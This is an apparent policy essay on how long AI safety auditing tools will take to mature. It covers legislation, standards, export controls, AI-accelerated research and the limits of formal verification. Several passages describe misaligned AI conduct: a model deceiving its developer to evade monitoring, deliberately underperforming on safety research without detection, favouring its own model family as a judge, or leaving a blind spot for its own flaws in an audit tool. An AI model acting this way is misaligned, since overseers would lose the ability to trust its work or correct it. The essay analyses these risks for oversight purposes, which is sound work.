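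The circular problem could return at step 3, because nobody can currently show that a method would catch a well-hidden goal. If the department interprets "adequate" strictly, it may license nobody, and the requirement to hire an evaluator would never begin. If it interprets the word loosely, it will approve weak methods. The process would also be slow. If the department took six months after writing the rules to grant the first licence, developers could wait until two years after the bill became law to hire anyone.

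A shortage of evaluators is another worry. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse, compares the plan to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the evaluators' capacity every year, but this would only document any shortage.

According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test models before release. The programme would have to start within 90 days and test for "scheming behavior", among other dangers. That is enough time to start running existing tests, but not to develop and validate a test for scheming.

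Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that companies could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the result. Registration could get evaluators working sooner than licensing would. But if the department doesn't judge their methods, evaluators have less reason to improve them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

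| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Required of companies that sign the code, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
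| FRONTIER Act | In committee, being rewritten | Yearly compliance audit; licensed evaluators for the largest developers |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not passed | Government tests before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Periodic evaluation by registered evaluators |

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass in its present form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). When a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill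 that hasn't passed.

The bill's rules on incidents could matter as much as its rules on evaluators to people who build auditing tools. Developers would have 72 hours to report serious incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Researchers need naturally occurring flaws like this to validate their tools, but the reports would be confidential, and the department's yearly report to Congress would contain only anonymised, combined information. Researchers would learn much more if officials could give them the details of each case under security rules.

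### Europe's late standards

Laws often leave technical details to standards bodies. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and officially published, is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI, such as systems that help employers choose whom to hire.

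| Step | Planned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk AI | April 2025, then August 2025 | First one published in October 2026; the rest unfinished |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |
| Standards for general-purpose models | No date | Not requested as of October 2026 |

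The first standard took 41 months, although the Commission had allowed 23 months for the whole set. It covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, so it was probably easier to write than a standard for testing whether a model is safe. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the first one also took 41 months, it would appear in June 2030. If a new model came out every five months, eight would be released during that time.

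The missing standards delayed the law. When the Commission proposed the postponement, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to be ready before the high-risk rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

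Soares (2026) points out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delay also has a lasting downside, because the high-risk rules don't generally apply to systems already on the market unless someone significantly modifies them. A hiring system that goes on sale before December 2027 could therefore escape the rules indefinitely, which gives companies a reason to release risky systems early.

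Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the delay comes from difficult technical questions and how much from disagreement among the people writing the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness about the process.

### How a standard can freeze a method

Setting a standard too early can do more harm than setting it late. Once companies can satisfy the law by running a particular test, they have little reason to pay for a better one, especially if it might find more problems. Auditors learn and sell the official procedure. Developers also find out what the test measures, and the next generation of models may be trained on descriptions of the test.

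European car testing shows how long a flawed test can stay in official use. Until 2017, carmakers measured fuel use and carbon dioxide on a laboratory driving cycle that regulators had last updated in 1997. The cycle had gentle acceleration and left manufacturers many legal ways to get a good result. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and about 40% in 2015. Over that period, manufacturers had become better at passing the test.

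An AI test could go out of date quickly. If regulators had based their official test on the easiest models in *AuditBench*, companies would have bought tools that mostly don't help on the hardest ones.

Regulators can reduce this danger by standardising how to test a tool instead of which tool to use. A standard could specify who plants the flaws, how different they must be from one another, how many clean models to include and how to count misses. These rules would probably stay useful through several changes of method. Regulators could also set an expiry date for each approved set of test models, since models and developers will eventually learn to recognise them.

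### Using export controls to gain time

Governments can also try to give the tools more time by slowing the arrival of more dangerous AI. Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China partly for this reason. He thinks well-enforced controls could give the United States and its allies a one- or two-year lead, and that they could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He expects that without a lead, competition with China would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

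One or two extra years could matter a great deal for a tool that is nearly ready, but they wouldn't cover the two to five years that Scher and Thiergart estimated for the main FlexHEG design, even if work began immediately. The argument also assumes that American companies would agree to slow down once they were ahead. A lead over China doesn't reduce competition among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each could use the extra time to try to beat the others.

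US policy on chip exports has been unstable. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. By early December, leaders of both parties in Congress wanted to tighten the rules. If a research plan depends on a two-year lead, a single policy change could eliminate that lead.

### The request of July 2026

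On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that AI which automates research could improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

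Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown at the time. Asking for the option is a sensible way out of the circular problem, because a government can pay for tools before it decides whether to make a law that needs them. It also let people with very different views of the risk sign the same text. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably.

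The request doesn't explain what "pacing" would involve, and IFP calls the term vague. Under IFP's proposed definition, governments would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power from that research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today. To build the tools, IFP wants CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would coordinate shared test hardware and the building of a fully verifiable data centre.

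Engineers need to know which rules their tools will help check. According to Amodo, a pacing agreement might require companies to prove, for example, that certain chips are running models rather than training them, that the model in use is one that passed agreed tests, or that training follows an agreed program. Some tools can support several of these claims, but others only one. Amodo therefore wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most. They could do this now, at almost no cost and without passing a law.

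### Limiting the pace itself

Slower development could help safety tools in a way that extra money can't, because the models they are used on would be replaced less often. Suppose auditors need *v* months after each new model to measure a tool's error rate on it, and a new model arrives every *r* months. If *r* is greater than *v*, they have a valid error rate for the current model a fraction 1 − *v*/*r* of the time. In the earlier example, *v* was eight months and *r* was five, so they never had a valid error rate. With a new model every year, they would have one a third of the time, and with a new model every two years, two-thirds of the time.

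This works only if the limit covers models that companies use internally. If a company released one model every two years but kept training new ones in private, auditors of its internal systems would be no better off. Slower progress would also delay benefits such as new medicines, so IFP wants any limit to target only the riskiest research.

The US government can already stop a model without a mature safety test. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export restrictions halted access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and that the government lifted them on 30 June. But officials lack a dependable way to decide when a model needs to be stopped and when it is safe to restart.

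Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced it. That attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

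The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until the government has set up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress could create such an agency within months, long before its staff had reliable safety tools.

A pause could instead last until auditors had demonstrated a specified error rate on independently planted flaws. No developer could proceed without better tools, so each would have a strong commercial reason to fund and share them. Developers would have an equally strong reason to lobby for an easy test, so the people who set it would need to be independent of them.

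## How far AI researchers shorten the wait

AI systems now do much of the work of building safety tools, and they have cut years of work to days where a machine can check the result. They have sped up validation less, because it depends on evidence that arrives slowly. If 40% of a ten-year wait for a tool can't be shortened and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the wait falls to 4.6 years. The same AI systems also speed up the development of the models that the tools have to check.

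### What AI already does

Programming is the easiest step to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, mostly because Claude was writing it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to a similar figure. All implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

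Employees' own estimates are higher. Those using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had also seen programmers misjudge AI's effect in its early 2025 trial, summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. In that trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%. The tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

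AI can also run experiments. IFP describes an Anthropic project in which models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time (five to seven days) managed 23%. That is one problem and two people, and the problem came with a score that showed whether an idea had worked. Still, the models did the whole cycle of research, not just the programming. By August 2026 Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

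AI models also label features, act as auditing agents and search for jailbreaks. Anthropic's automated system completes a jailbreak search in a day or two. Two more of the company's goals, both due on 1 January 2027, depend on similar work by AI. Anthropic wants a system that investigates attacks on its products with little or no human help. It also wants AI to check records of all its critical development work for signs of theft or sabotage by people or models.

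### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal software verification is the clearest case of AI removing a bottleneck. It proves that a program has a stated property on every input the proof covers, whereas an ordinary test checks for failures on only some inputs. A small separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step of the proof. Until recently, formal verification took so much expert labour that it was impractical for most projects. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

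Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work went like this:

1. Claude took an existing fuzz test, which feeds a library large numbers of inputs in the hope of crashing it, and turned it into a precise mathematical statement. The statement was that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the test program fail.
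2. It wrote a proof of the statement for the compiled code, the instructions that a processor actually runs.
3. A proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected the proof.
4. Where a bug made the statement false, Claude repaired the code and proved the statement for the new version.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

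The comparison with seL4 flatters Claude somewhat. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. The new proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time, in a simulated version of Linux, as РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* notes. But the saving in labour is real, and it isn't limited to software. Anthropic expected a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take several years, and its model finished one in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*

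AI is well suited to writing proofs because a proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model must try again. This could help a good deal with treaty verification. Two rival states could each use their own checker to verify the software in a monitoring device, even if an AI built by one of them had written the proof.

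However, somebody has to say what the proof should establish. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that verifying an application starts with a formal specification of how it should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Engineers can write at least part of that specification for a monitoring device, but nobody knows how to write "this model has no hidden goal" as a mathematical statement about billions of weights.

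A proof also doesn't rule out flaws in the parts of a system it doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a compression program that had been proved correct with the proof checker Lean, and finding a memory error in the underlying software that Lean programs need to run. A state that wanted to defeat a verified monitoring device would look for flaws like this, or attack the device's enclosure.

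### Knowing what to look for

Anthropic has measured how much it helps to tell an AI what to check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 known logic bugs, cases where a program breaks a rule, often unwritten, that it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 searched for each bug twice, once with only the source code and once with the rule the bug broke as well.

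| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code and trying out suspicious inputs | 11 | 20 |
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out the inputs that lead to each part of a program | 0 | 13, of which the software confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing, with AI assistance | 0 | 1 |

The middle column matches the situation of someone auditing a model for unknown flaws. The right-hand column is closer to testing for a behaviour that a researcher has already named. That job is easier, and auditing agents have also done much better at it.

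Models are improving quickly even without the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug by code review, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, because the recent models could recall most of the bugs that were public by the end of 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found zero, one and five, which is still a clear improvement.

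Once AI makes flaws easy to find, people become the bottleneck. In a large scan of open-source software, an early Mythos model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them serious. Anthropic reported that experts, mostly at outside security firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of the serious ones and that 90.6% were real. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026), the company said that verification, disclosure and patching were now the limiting steps. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

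Model audits will probably run into the same problem. Agents can already produce thousands of suspicious transcripts, but somebody has to decide which are evidence of a real flaw. An expert can usually confirm or rule out a suspected software flaw by running the program, but there may be no comparable test for a model's motives.

### Has research sped up?

Speeding up individual steps doesn't necessarily speed up research as a whole. The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Much of the public evidence for this estimate comes from an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in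 training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old one.

The exact figure depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, but he does so by arguing that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez quotes a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the index was never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders can't check his claim.

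In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as late as August, and the difference between public and unreleased models may also explain that result. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models, not to AI doing research.

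METR's result may not hold for other companies. According to the essay *My picture of the present in AI*, AI probably speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind.

None of these estimates is for safety research. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, and METR warns that it may exaggerate how much AI has improved overall. Validating a safety tool tends to be loosely specified work, with results that are hard to check.

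### Where AI researchers fall short

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by helping people, not by contributing on its own, Infobae reports. McCandlish says in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that METR concluded AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. IFP finds signs that models are getting better at deciding which experiments are worth trying, but considers this evidence less clear than the evidence on programming.

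According to *My picture of the present in AI*, it has become more common for nobody, including the AI, to understand well how a piece of AI-written code works or what it assumes. The essay points out that much AI research can tolerate this. This is a bigger problem for safety tools, because an unnoticed error in an audit tool can look like a clean result.

A laboratory might well have one copy of an AI design an audit method and another copy judge the results. The judge could then approve the method for the wrong reasons, much as some of Petri's judges seem to favour models from their own family.

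A model might even deliberately underperform on safety research, and researchers could easily miss it. The auditors in the UK's sandbagging game did worse than chance at identifying models that hid their abilities. If such a model tested an audit method and got poor results, researchers couldn't tell whether the method was bad or the model had underperformed. They might drop a good idea, or repeat the experiment themselves and lose the time that AI was supposed to save.

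### The limit on acceleration

Suppose that a share *f* of the wait can't be shortened and AI does everything else *k* times faster. The new wait, as a fraction of the old one, is

*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With *f* = 0.4 and *k* = 10, the result is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46. The whole project runs 1/0.46 ≈ 2.2 times as fast, so ten years become 4.6. Even faster AI could save at most another 0.6 years, because four of the ten years cannot be shortened.

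| Share that nothing can shorten | Ten-year wait if the rest goes 10 times faster | Ten-year wait if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 2.8 years | 2 years |
| 40% | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 70% | 7.3 years | 7 years |

The 40% is an assumption, but a plausible one. If Anthropic's staff were 12 times as productive and the company's progress only doubled, the formula would put *f* at about 45%. This isn't a measurement, because the self-reports are too unreliable and some of the progress comes from extra computing power rather than labour. But the calculation does show how a huge gain in individual productivity can produce only a modest gain for the whole company.

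The share of the wait that AI researchers cannot shorten varies a great deal between tools. It must be small for automated red-teaming, where the system can try an attack and immediately see whether it worked. It is larger for interpretability, which needs naturally occurring flaws with known causes, and probably larger still for treaty hardware, which factories have to make and governments have to agree to.

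Unlike extra staff, AI can shorten each step in a sequence, such as finding out why an audit tool failed and then redesigning it. AI may therefore be able to shorten part of what counted as serial time when people did the research, and *f* should include only the waiting that remains.

The 4.6-year estimate is optimistic for two reasons. First, the tenfold speedup may not be available yet. If it arrives after two years of work at the ordinary pace, the total becomes 2 + 8 × 0.46 ≈ 5.7 years. Second, AI may work less well on safety than on other research. If *k* were only 5, for illustration, the wait would be 5.2 years. That adds only 0.6 years, so a model that secretly held back would do more harm by making its results untrustworthy than by working slowly.

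### The same labour on the other side

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment. Such a system would shorten the wait for safety tools, but it would also speed up the arrival of the models those tools are meant to examine.

These effects can cancel out, as in the earlier example of a tool that takes eight months to revalidate when a new model arrives every five. If AI shortens revalidation to 3.7 months, by the same formula, the tool would have a valid error rate about a quarter of the time instead of never. But if AI also doubles the pace of development, so that a new model arrives every two and a half months, the tool would again never have one. Faster progress might instead bring bigger jumps between models at the old intervals. Auditors would then have more time with each model, but less reason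 to think that results from the previous one still apply.

Forecasts of AI capability give a rough deadline:

| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI fully automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large, top research teams | Plausible from early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
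| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Full automation of AI research | By 2028 |
| A simple METR model | AI does over 99% of AI research tasks | By 2032 |

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its forecasts in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The last two rows come from IFP. According to Rodriguez, Shlegeris now sees about a one-in-three chance that companies build superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez also reports that Anthropic has told investors it has crossed its own threshold for accelerated research. Anthropic based that judgement partly on what it expects from its next models.

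These forecasts are not fully independent. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory, and METR's report on Anthropic led several other forecasters to revise their forecasts. If that report's estimate is too high, many of the dates are too early. IFP adds that even full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate, for example if data runs short or if gains on tasks with checkable answers don't carry over to messier ones. However, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had recently expected the change to take longer, so their errors have not all been toward dates that were too early.

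Taken at face value, the dates leave very little time. With *f* at 40% and a tenfold speed-up starting now, a tool could be ready by the end of 2028 only if it needed no more than about 4.3 years of work at the ordinary pace, or by the end of 2027 only if it needed no more than a little over two. Better location checks and automated audits for openly misbehaving models could be ready in time. A ten-year programme to detect well-hidden goals would still take until the middle of 2031.

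A tool that matures after such a date would still have some use, since companies will go on training models. But people would have to rely on weaker checks when AI first designs its own successors.

### Which side gains more

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, set out the hopeful view in a 2024 essay. He described a middle period in which AI can do research but is not yet far more capable than people, and developers get it to do their safety "homework". He expected that any adequate safeguards for strongly superhuman systems would probably depend on a surge of AI-accelerated safety research in that period. He also warned that the period could end abruptly.

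Safety research could gain a lot from AI researchers. The field has few experienced people, and a company that can run many copies of a capable model no longer has to wait for more people to be trained. It can change how much of this labour goes to safety at any time by reassigning computing power. Stronger models are also better auditors, as the bug-finding scores show. Some of the results stay valid as new AI models appear. For example, a proof about a monitoring device's software holds until that software changes.

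AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because it does best where it can try something, get a score and try again. Capabilities research can be scored on measures such as training efficiency and benchmark results, and Anthropic's models already speed up the training of a model more than people do in the same amount of time. Much of safety research can't be scored because there is no ground truth to check results against. Capabilities research also starts with far more staff and computing power, and it earns money. Companies could direct most of their AI labour to safety, but competition gives each of them a reason not to.

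The evidence so far favors the second case for interpretability and for audits that look for hidden goals. Red-teaming and software verification are exceptions because they get feedback as quickly as capabilities research does. Anthropic now says automated research could outpace safety measures. By 15 January 2027, it plans to publish a framework for targeting the pace of development or explain why it hasn't.

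Bowman's plan also needs models to do honest work before anyone has fully solved how to make them honest. He thought developers could tolerate some remaining risk at this stage, since they would not yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour in time. This argument is less convincing for a model that quietly does poor safety research, because developers may see no obvious sign of it.

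Part of the answer is to test an AI-built audit tool independently, the way a machine-written proof can be checked without trusting the machine. An AI could build the tool while people, or a separately developed system, keep a collection of models with planted flaws that the AI has never seen. If the tool finds 95 of 100 planted flaws, that score is valid whatever the AI's motives were. The AI could still deliberately leave a blind spot for flaws like its own, so the collection would have to include the kinds of flaws that the testers most suspect the AI has.
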